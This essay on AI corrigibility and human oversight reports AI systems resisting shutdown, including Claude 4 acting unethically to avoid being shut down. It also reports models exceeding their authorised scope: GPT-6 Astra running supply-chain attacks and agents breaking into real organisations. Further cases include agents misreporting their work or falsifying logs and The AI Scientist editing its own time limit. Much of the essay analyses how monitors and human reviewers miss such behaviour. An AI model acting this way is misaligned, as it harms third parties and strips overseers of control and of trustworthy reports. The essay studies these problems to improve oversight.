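Whatever rule OpenAI had given its on-call staff, a decision to stop the test would have helped only if it stopped the agents. Approvals, access limits and stop buttons work only if the agent can't or won't get around them. Some researchers think nobody can count on an agent being unable to do so once it is more capable than its overseers, because it may find a way that none of them thought of. They conclude that developers must build agents that have no reason to look for one.

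If developers penalise an agent for deceiving them instead of building it to accept correction, it may still gain from misleading them, and so have a reason to search for ways of doing so that the penalty doesn't cover. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. They think developers have already made a mistake if their system runs such a search, even if the developers expect the search to fail.

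This is a good argument against relying on outside limits alone, but not against having them. A bank needs both honest staff and a locked vault. An agent that accepts correction can still delete the wrong database, and its overseers can correct only the mistakes they notice.

### What a correctable agent would do

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. The agent must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the agent should tend to repair it, or at least tell them. It must also preserve their ability to correct it as it modifies itself or creates other agents. Soares and colleagues consider a failure to produce corrigible agents reason enough to give up on a project.

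To study the idea in miniature, they imagine an agent with a shutdown button and ask what goal it should have. They set five conditions:

1. The agent has a reason to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents, or new versions of itself, only if they will obey shutdown commands too.
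5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal task.

They knew of no goal that met all five.

### Why rewarding shutdown fails

An agent rewarded for shutting down when told to may still have a reason to prevent the instruction, depending on the size of the reward. Suppose finishing the task is worth 10 to the agent and there is a 20% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. The agent can make sure nobody presses it, but doing so reduces the value it gets from the task to 9.9. If it doesn't interfere, it can expect 0.8 × 10 plus 0.2 times the reward for shutting down. The agent therefore does better by interfering whenever that reward is below 9.5.

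A large reward creates the opposite problem. Suppose the agent could raise the chance of a shutdown to 60%, again by giving up 0.1, if it behaved badly enough to alarm people. The agent gains from doing this whenever the reward is above 10.1. The developers therefore have to choose a reward between 9.5 and 10.1, and that range narrows as the agent has to give up less to interfere. If it gives up only 0.01, the range is 9.95 to 10.01. A more capable agent will presumably find ways to interfere that require giving up less, so developers would have to set the reward most precisely for the agents they understand least.

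They would also have to keep adjusting the reward, because the value of carrying on changes as the agent works. Soares and colleagues examine a technique called utility indifference, which does this automatically. It adds a correction to the agent's reward for shutting down:

correction = E[value of the task | no press] − E[value of shutting down | press]

E stands for the average value the agent expects. With this correction, the agent always expects as much value from shutting down as from carrying on, so it won't give up any of the task's value to change the chance that someone presses the button. It also shuts down properly if someone does press it.

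However, the agent will not make any effort to keep the button useful. Soares and colleagues imagine it running a construction project and writing the software for the heavy machinery. If making the machines obey a shutdown command takes even slightly more effort, the agent leaves that feature out. A botched shutdown would be bad by the agent's own measure, but the correction fully compensates the agent for the loss.

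The technique also makes the agent reason as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so that just watching the toss is worth 5. If the agent arranges to be shut down when the coin lands tails, heads is the only result in which nobody presses the button, and the agent values the arrangement at 10. It therefore has a reason to take wild gambles and get itself shut down whenever it loses.

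Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, proposes making shutdown the agent's goal. If such an agent escaped control and reached its own off-button, it would shut itself down and do no further harm. Soares and colleagues had objected that such an agent might do damage to get people to shut it down, but Goldstein argues that this problem is not so serious. Designers would still face an awkward choice about whether to let the agent reach the button, because an agent that can reach it will shut itself down instead of working, while one that can't may have something to gain by alarming the people who can.

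Even if an agent had a perfect goal, it would still be unclear what shutting it down involves. If the agent is controlling cranes on a building site, stopping them all at once could endanger people nearby, but winding the work down safely might require part of the agent to keep running for days.

### The off-switch game

Another approach is to make the agent unsure what people want, so that it learns something useful from an attempt to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action that would be worth U to the person, where U may be positive or negative. It can act at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

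The robot wants whatever is best for the person, but only the person knows U. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this assumption explicit by having Nature choose U and reveal it only to the person.

A rational person allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative. Waiting therefore produces U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which is the larger of U and 0 every time. Its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. Without the person's help, the robot has to choose one option for all cases, so the best it can expect is the larger of E[U] and 0. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, its average can't be less than either of theirs:

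E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

If the robot is unsure whether the action's utility, U, is positive or negative, waiting is strictly better, because the robot loses nothing when the action is good and avoids the harm when it is bad.

Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −20, and the robot thinks there is a 90% chance of +10. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Deferring to a person who never makes mistakes is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

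Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. They allow a good action with probability 1 − e, which contributes 9 × (1 − e), and allow a bad one with probability e, which contributes −2e. Deferring is now worth 9 − 11e, which is more than the 7 from acting only if e is below 2/11, or about 18%.

| Robot's estimate of the chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Deferring is the best option if e is below |
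|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 5 − 15e | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01e | 0.2% |

At 50%, the robot would rather switch itself off than act at once, so deferring has to beat 0.

### Confident agents and fallible people

The more confident the robot is, the more reliable a person must be for it to defer to them. At 90% confidence, it would defer to a fairly careless overseer, but at 99% it would bypass anyone who makes the wrong decision more than one time in 50. Few people reviewing complicated work could meet that standard. If the robot is completely certain, it has nothing to learn from the person, so any chance that they will make a mistake is a reason to bypass them.

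In this model, the agent's reason to bypass people comes entirely from the good actions they would stop. If the person approved every bad action but never refused a good one, deferring at 90% would be worth 9 − 2 = 7, exactly as much as acting at once. Overseers of an agent more capable than themselves would be sensible to refuse anything they don't understand, but in the model that policy gives a confident agent its strongest reason to avoid asking. Approving everything would remove that reason but provide no protection.

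Waiting may also reduce the payoff. If it does so by 1, an agent that is 90% confident its action is good does better by waiting only if the person's error rate is below 9%, rather than 18%. At 99% confidence, any reduction above 0.2 makes acting at once better, even if the person never errs.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise that an agent should not always defer to a human. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. They advise designers to represent an agent's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. They also find that it is harder to induce an agent to defer when it has more actions to choose from, which is a problem for designers of general-purpose agents.

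### Objections to relying on uncertainty

Soares and colleagues had rejected a simpler version of this idea a year earlier. They imagined a system meant to maximise people's inner satisfaction but unsure what produces it. The system would have a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better. If its horrified programmers tried to switch it off, it would still resist, because its only uncertainty is about how to achieve that goal.

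The off-switch game shows how a well-meaning agent could remain correctable, but it offers much less reassurance about a misaligned one. The robot in the game treats the person's decision as evidence about what is really valuable, whatever the programmers first wrote down, because the game stipulates that the robot wants what is best for the person. Developers would have to produce that aim through training, and if they fail, the robot learns nothing from the person's decision about the goal it actually has. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the robot regards the off switch as a random event, like a lightning strike, either acting at once or switching itself off is always at least as good as waiting for the person to decide.

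Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the robot in their model can learn about U only from the person at the switch. If it had many other sources of information, as an agent with internet access does, it might do better to disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has since proved a more pessimistic result, which Thorstad (2026) examines in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome in which its shutdown button stays unpressed will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing it. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the outcome, not about whether it has tampered with the button.

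Thorstad replies that this ignores how a request can change what an agent chooses to do. For example, his dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it on the ground, but drops it when told to. He adds that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on might be disastrous, as in the off-switch game. An agent that respects people's wishes also won't treat tampering after such a request as merely another way to reach the same outcome. Thornley argues that it would be hard to build agents that always do what people want. Thorstad agrees, but says an agent that sometimes fails to do so is very different from one that causes a catastrophe after people have emphatically told it to stop.

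He is right that the theorem alone doesn't take us that far. But an agent that "respects people's wishes" is close to what, according to this view, developers should build, so his reply cannot show that they will succeed. Whether they do depends on training and on how the resulting models behave.

### How developers train for it

Developers can use trial-and-error training to reward a model for asking when it is unsure of its authority, stopping when told to, and honestly reporting what it has done.

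In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants its models to have. Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority, during the current period of AI development, to not undermining appropriate human oversight. This generally comes ahead of Claude's other values, including its wider ethical judgement. Claude may disagree with Anthropic and may refuse to help with something it considers wrong, as a conscientious objector would. But it should object openly, and should not use deception or sabotage, try to escape, or resist shutdown or retraining. Anthropic's reason is that its training methods are imperfect, so a model could have harmful values or mistaken beliefs without knowing it.

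Anthropic wants this commitment to hold even when Claude is confident in its own judgement, which is when the agent in the off-switch game loses its incentive to defer. The game helps explain why a developer might want that. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that an action is good, and its overseer errs 5% of the time. If the agent's confidence is justified, the average payoff from deferring is about 0.3 lower than from acting. If the true chance that the action is good is only 50%, the average payoff from acting is about 9.3 lower than from deferring. Always deferring therefore does better overall if the agent's confidence is misplaced in this way more than about 3% of the time. Few developers could honestly claim that their agents are more reliable than that on unfamiliar tasks.

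A model may not keep a written commitment in situations unlike those in training. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, whose work Thorstad also discusses, construct a new situation in which most of the goals that fit a model's training would lead it to avoid shutdown. Like the power-seeking theorem, their argument gives all those goals equal weight, and Thorstad again objects. He points out that someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will know not to steal an albino snake. But models can also carry over bad lessons. The most active model in July carried over the probing that its training had rewarded.

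Some researchers are instead trying to use training to remove an agent's reason to resist shutdown. In 2026 experiments described by Thorstad, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid, where an agent could sometimes make its run last longer. The reward taught the agents to choose between short and long runs at random and to collect as many coins as possible whatever the length. The agents came close to the ideal on both measures. An agent that doesn't prefer longer runs has no reason to resist shutdown to get one.

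Thorstad objects that this indifference carries a high "safety tax", a loss of performance that developers accept for the sake of safety. If an agent could collect one coin in a short run and ten in a long one, choosing between them at random would give it an average of 5.5. The more valuable the longer run, the more the agent loses. Whether the added safety justifies that loss depends partly on how often agents would otherwise resist, which can't be determined from an experiment with coins on a grid.

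### Shutdown experiments

The best-known evidence comes from Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI. Thorstad calls its study, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, the most comprehensive assessment of resistance to shutdown so far. The researchers gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

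The three most capable models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. According to Thorstad, they resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. But nobody had yet told them to allow the shutdown, and they still had an unfinished task. The results changed when the researchers added instructions:

| Instruction | Share of runs in which models resisted |
|---|---|
| None about complying with shutdown | 88% to 95% across the three models |
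| Comply with shutdown requests | GPT-5: 0%; o3: 2%; Grok 4: 72% |
| Comply even if this interferes with the task | Grok 4: 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | Grok 4: 2% |

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that unclear instructions explained much of the remaining resistance. Thorstad reports that when they strengthened the request and told three leading models how to comply with it, resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that they were being shut down so they could be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. If the models had been trying to preserve themselves, that explanation should have increased their resistance.

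This makes it unlikely that most of the resistance came from anything like a will to survive. A model may treat the instructions to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown as conflicting, and give too much weight to the first. That is still a safety problem, because an overseer in an emergency may not have time to explain a shutdown or word the request perfectly, and the first condition of corrigibility requires the agent to stop anyway. Grok 4's results are hard to dismiss because "comply even if this interferes with the task" is about as clear as most people would manage under pressure.

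Thorstad adds that the study used only one kind of task, that whether the models stopped made no difference to anyone's safety, and that most of the trouble came from one model. He thinks the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Anthropic got a different result in 2025, when it placed Claude 4 in a fictional company and let it discover that a supervisor planned to shut it down. Claude 4 acted unethically to get the shutdown cancelled. That scenario was also artificial, but it involved no confusion about how to comply.

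Together, the experiments show that resistance is possible in current systems and depends heavily on the wording and setting. They do not show how often it occurs in ordinary use.

### Whether agents stay within their authority

An agent can accept every shutdown and still do things that nobody authorised, so respecting the limits of a task when nobody intervenes matters as much as accepting correction.

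In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released that month. The institute gave the model security work with a limited scope and checked whether it went outside that scope to carry out supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people's systems rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and none for GPT-5.5. The institute used a smaller set of tests for GPT-5.5, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

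Unclear instructions explain part of this result, as they did with the shutdown tests, but not all of it. After the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. Eastern Eye reports that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

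Astra was also the only one of the three models that asked for permission. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In the off-switch game, deferring helps because the answer contains information about the action. "Use your best judgement" gives no such information, so an agent that goes ahead after that reply has gained nothing by asking, though the exchange leaves a record that looks like consent. An agent built to accept correction would have to treat an uninformative answer as a reason to wait, at least before doing something that could harm other people.

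These tests do not show how often Astra would attack real software. The institute had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and it says the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. Based on the transcripts and earlier incidents, the institute thinks Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in the company's own tests, Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In one OpenAI simulation, Astra's behaviour drew 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, against 73 for Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* by the security company Socket. However, Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol.

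The two sets of results can both be right, because a model may behave better across a large range of tasks and worse in the situations where breaking the rules would help it most. AISI drew on past incidents to design its tests, so it was testing situations where trouble was likely. OpenAI's figures are probably more useful for deciding whether to use Astra for office work, and AISI's for deciding whether to run it without other safeguards. Even a rate of 34 flags in 54,218 tasks would mean more than 600 flags in a million tasks.

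OpenAI's safety report on Astra, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also covers tests of whether the model respects an automatic reviewer, obeys warnings and leaves a honeypot alone while working on difficult ExploitGym problems. A honeypot is an opportunity that testers plant to tempt the model into breaking the rules. Six days after publishing the report, OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

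### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the day AISI published its findings, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It also fell short in telling users about its work, and in some internal tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and used external tools when this was unsafe. A different model had got past OpenAI's network restrictions on 20 September.

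GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in one respect, as it was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before finishing a difficult task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports Jain as saying that it is still hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. A login page or a missing file may be an obstacle the user wants the agent to get past, or a limit it is supposed to respect. Training that rewards finishing the task will tend to teach the agent to treat both the same way, unless it also rewards stopping at the right places. This is a more ordinary version of the tension between Soares and colleagues' fifth condition, that an agent should otherwise get on with its task, and their other four.

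According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI planned to look for the root cause and do more trial-and-error training that rewards the correct behaviour, while keeping the same underlying model for later versions. OpenAI held back a more capable product because of its results on tests of authority and honesty, which shows that such tests can affect a commercial decision. But the further training could fix the behaviour the tests measured without fixing the disposition behind it.

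OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later, on 17 November, as Bloomberg reports in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This is disappointing, because OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly over how it reported its work. However, the comparison with GPT-6 Astra does not show whether GPT-6.2 Astra improved on the shelved version. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. If a model can tell a test from real work, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence that it will accept correction outside it.

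## Can people keep up with many fast agents?

An agent that behaves well in a test may not behave well afterwards, so somebody has to watch what agents do in real work. People who favour human supervision think a well-organised team can watch the actions that matter. Others think supervision fails once many agents are working faster than anyone can read. Part of the disagreement is about how much the agents do and how much people can check.

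### The arithmetic of review

In an example with invented numbers, a company runs 1,000 agents that each take 60 actions an hour, or 60,000 actions an hour altogether. If a person needs 20 seconds to judge one action, reviewing an hour's actions takes about 333 hours, so the company needs about 333 people reviewing at all times. To cover nights and weekends with staff who work 40 hours a week, it would have to employ about 1,400 reviewers for its 1,000 agents.

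A monitor, a program that reads the agents' activity and flags what a person should see, greatly reduces this work. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor flags 95% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. Each hour the agents take an average of 6 harmful actions, and the monitor flags 5.7 of them along with about 600 harmless ones. Four people can review all 606 flags, but fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged actions is harmful.

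The monitor is not especially bad. Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to 1, so a 1% error rate on the harmless ones produces about 100 times as many flags as there are harmful actions. Changing one assumption at a time shows what matters most:

| Assumption | Flags an hour | Share that are real | Reviewers needed at once | Harmful actions a day that no person sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
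| As above | 606 | 1 in 106 | 4 | 7 |
| Only 1 action in 100,000 is harmful | 601 | About 1 in 1,050 | 4 | Fewer than 1 |
| The monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions | 66 | 1 in 12 | 1 | 7 |
| Each flag takes four minutes to judge | 606 | 1 in 106 | 41 | 7 |
| A second monitor drops 90% of the false flags and 5% of the real ones | 65 | 1 in 12 | 1 | 14 |

If the agents behave better, reviewers get almost as many flags, but only a tenth as many real ones. A second monitor filters out most of the false alarms, but it doubles the number of harmful actions that reviewers never see.

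In the original example, each reviewer sees about 150 flags an hour, of which one or two are real. Someone who dismissed every flag unread would be right more than 99% of the time. Reviewers therefore get a lot of practice at dismissing flags and very little at recognising harm. A manager who judges reviewers by how many flags they clear will also reward those who read least.

The example is too pessimistic about long attacks, however, because an attack that lasts for days involves many harmful actions, and people may need to recognise only one of them. If reviewers miss half the harmful actions they see, and each miss is independent, the chance of missing ten in a row is about 1 in 1,000. But misses often have a common cause. A reviewer who expects a hacking test to look like an attack may dismiss the tenth flag for the same reason as the first. Recognition may also not be enough. OpenAI's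 on-call staff traced the June alert to the company's agents and still let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### How well people find agents' mistakes

Experiments can measure how often people recognise a mistake when they look at one. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of agents. The participants used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent works in a web browser and shows its user a plan, screenshots and a written log of its steps.

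In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again. The result was still wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task.

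In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find a child's ticket price and estimated one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got to the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items added to the cart, but the cart held only two. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." People might take more care over a bank transfer than a pizza, but these participants may already have been more careful than usual because they knew the researchers were watching them.

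The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

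For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that linked the checklist to the full log and compared it with the ordinary one. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with about five minutes for each. Those who found an error took about 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. But accuracy barely changed. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface and 35 of 48 with the old one.

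The averages in the paper imply that participants found 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the two extra correct judgements with the new one came from rejecting fewer right answers. The new interface also made participants faster and more confident, even when they missed an error. In those cases, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in finding errors. Some participants also redid the task themselves, which would have made the two interfaces look more alike.

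These results suggest that the invented example overestimates human reviewers. If its reviewers recognised only 13 in 24 of the harmful actions they saw, about three an hour would get past both the monitor and the reviewers. This figure is only a rough guide, because the participants judged whole answers rather than single actions. They also took almost four minutes per answer, and at that speed the company would need about 40 reviewers instead of four.

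### Oversight in daily work

Laboratory sessions reveal little about how people use their own agents in everyday work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of whom used agents daily. To oversee an agent, the developers set limits before it started, planned the task with it, watched it run and reviewed the result.

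The first two kinds help with scale because one well-chosen limit can apply to every later action. But developers still had to review agents' code, which they found difficult, and they took shortcuts. Some treated passing automatic tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This saves a lot of time, but a program can pass its tests and still be wrong in ways the tests don't cover. This is more likely if the agent has learned to aim for the test result.

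Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, who had trouble recruiting from other companies. Interviews can show which shortcuts people take, but not how many mistakes get through as a result.

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork with specialists who had more time to check agents' work. A team in a computational biology laboratory gave agents such as Claude Code and Codex routine research tasks, then examined the results and the logs. Sometimes an agent appeared to have finished, but closer review showed that it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. Passi and Singh also mention The AI Scientist, a research system from the company Sakana AI. When its experiments exceeded a time limit, it tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster, which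 someone who read only the final result would not have known.

Passi and Singh conclude that overseers need to know an agent's abilities and limits, see what it is doing, have control over it and be able to intervene in time. Companies often provide a pause button and leave users to work out when to press it. Passi and Singh also argue that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent. Reliability also makes oversight harder because real problems are rare, so flags about the agent are nearly always false.

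### Whether using agents wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people get worse at oversight the more they do it. To judge an agent's work, a person needs to be skilled at that work, alert, and aware of what the agent has done so far. The paper argues that using agents undermines all three. Someone who no longer writes code gets less practice at spotting bad code. Someone who approves one routine request after another stops reading them. Someone who has not followed the work cannot easily take over when it goes wrong.

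Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* argues that the more an automated system does by itself, the less its operators practise and the less they know about its current state. They still have to step in when it fails, which is when they need that skill and knowledge most.

The claim that people lose attention is better supported. Mitchell and colleagues cite long-standing research in which people accepted an automated system's suggestions even when these were wrong, and recent accounts from programmers who find supervising agents tedious. The programmers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also said they felt distant from the code they had to review.

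The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite an early study that found decreased brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, but writing an essay with a chatbot differs from supervising an agent. They also cite cases in which experts relied too heavily on AI just outside their own field, such as an experienced developer using an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. That developer never had the skill, so could not have lost it by using agents. Researchers could test for skill loss directly by tracking how many planted errors the same reviewers caught over several months.

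The sources are also less independent than they look. Samir Passi co-wrote the position paper, the developer interviews and the Data & Society report, and his two co-authors on the position paper work at Hugging Face. The argument may still be right, but it would be more convincing if other groups had reached the same conclusion through their own measurements.

Mitchell and colleagues raise two further possibilities that deserve attention despite the lack of firm evidence. Beginners who start out with agents may never learn the skills that today's reviewers gained by doing the work themselves. And because developers commonly train models on human feedback, careless approvals could teach future models that bad behaviour is acceptable. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate reviewers, train them to notice fatigue and make sure they keep practising the underlying work. Pilots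 maintain their manual flying skills in much the same way, so loss of skill is probably avoidable if employers will pay for the practice.

### What AI monitors read and who can stop the work

People can't review everything agents do, so companies increasingly use one AI model to monitor another. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes monitors that examine an agent's chain of thought, its use of tools and sequences of its actions, because steps that look harmless separately can be harmful together. For example, an agent's job may include reading customer files and uploading reports, but probably not uploading a customer file it has read. The monitors look for signs of deception, cheating, sabotage, and attempts to take data or get round safeguards.

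People never see most of what the monitors scan. When a monitor flags something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify its security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If the teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

This last rule is an improvement because, without it, a responder who is unsure can let a test continue while investigating, and nobody has to justify the delay. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page, and says its eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

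Thirty minutes is still a long time for fast agents. If staff used both periods in full, the thousand agents in the example would take another 60,000 actions before anyone stopped them. The rule also seems to have done little on 20 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI published it. A run that day continued for more than two hours after a person began reviewing the alert. Either the alert did not receive the highest severity rating or the rule did not work as intended.

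Automatic shutdown would be much faster, but every false alarm would interrupt legitimate work. The monitor in the example would cause about 600 needless interruptions an hour. Companies will therefore probably reserve automatic shutdown for a few kinds of behaviour that are very serious and easy to recognise, and people will still have to judge the rest.

Any monitor also depends on the accuracy of the record it reads. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of the record in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined, always in small and obvious tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. These findings are hard to reconcile unless the monitors use a different record from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators. However, both reports found that agents wrote openly about such plans in their reasoning, so a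 monitor that read the reasoning would have had many plans to flag.

### OpenAI's claim about its production safeguards

OpenAI claims that the safeguards on its commercial products "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe". It had not applied them to the test in July, so it bases this claim on running them afterwards on records of what the agents did. OpenAI gives three kinds of evidence, some better than others.

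OpenAI's filters against hacking would have flagged the agents' answers in ExploitGym, but they would presumably also have flagged an agent doing only the hacking OpenAI had asked for. The filters could have blocked the whole test but could not have identified which agents were attacking Hugging Face.

The automatic reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions, which is more relevant, but OpenAI does not report how many harmless actions the reviewer would also have flagged. A reviewer that flagged everything would have caught every dangerous action too, but staff would soon have ignored it.

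OpenAI claims that its chain-of-thought monitors would have raised the alarm before the breach, but it is referring to the version running in late August. By then OpenAI had studied the incident closely and used what it learned to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour in old records. If the deployed version benefited from the same work, its success on the July records is not a good guide to how well it would detect new kinds of behaviour.

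Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have checked any of this. Wijk and colleagues had agreed with the company to leave the effectiveness of its safeguards out of their investigation, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. They think the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not test this. Outsiders could check the claim fairly easily if OpenAI let them run the monitors on a mix of July records and ordinary ones, without knowing beforehand which were which.

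### When investigators also depend on AI

Investigators have more time than someone answering an alert at night, but they also have too much to read. The transcripts of the July incident often ran to many millions of tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read a transcript of just one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. Reading all 1,300 transcripts at that length would have taken one person more than 30 years of full-time work, and the outside team had three people and six days on site.

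Wijk and colleagues therefore "heavily delegated" the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. They describe these agents as often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators caught these mistakes, some only after a while, and expect that they missed others. They checked samples by hand, but the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow.

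Bias was harder to deal with than outright error. In one case, an agent in the July attack used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made the change look harmless. The agent that summarised this for the investigators did not make clear that the proposal was deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent check the summary, it suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

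About 5% of the agents in the attack were running on Sol, so the investigators were relying on a model to report on misconduct that included its own. They saw no sign it had lied to them, but are not confident they would have noticed. They believe a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors, but say that without AI they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had.

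Anthropic had a similar experience after the July incident, when it searched about 141,000 of its own transcripts. It began the review on 23 July and by the next day had identified three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations during hacking tests. No team of people could have searched so many transcripts so quickly, but the search missed a fourth incident.

ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* quotes Anthropic's explanation that its scan "relied on an agentic search" and missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that staff found the missing transcripts in August while preparing material for METR. They included an incident from January, seven months earlier, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its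 assigned task impossible. The model tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test setup prevented this, and it went on to gain administrator access to another organisation's machine. It stopped only when it used up its computing budget.

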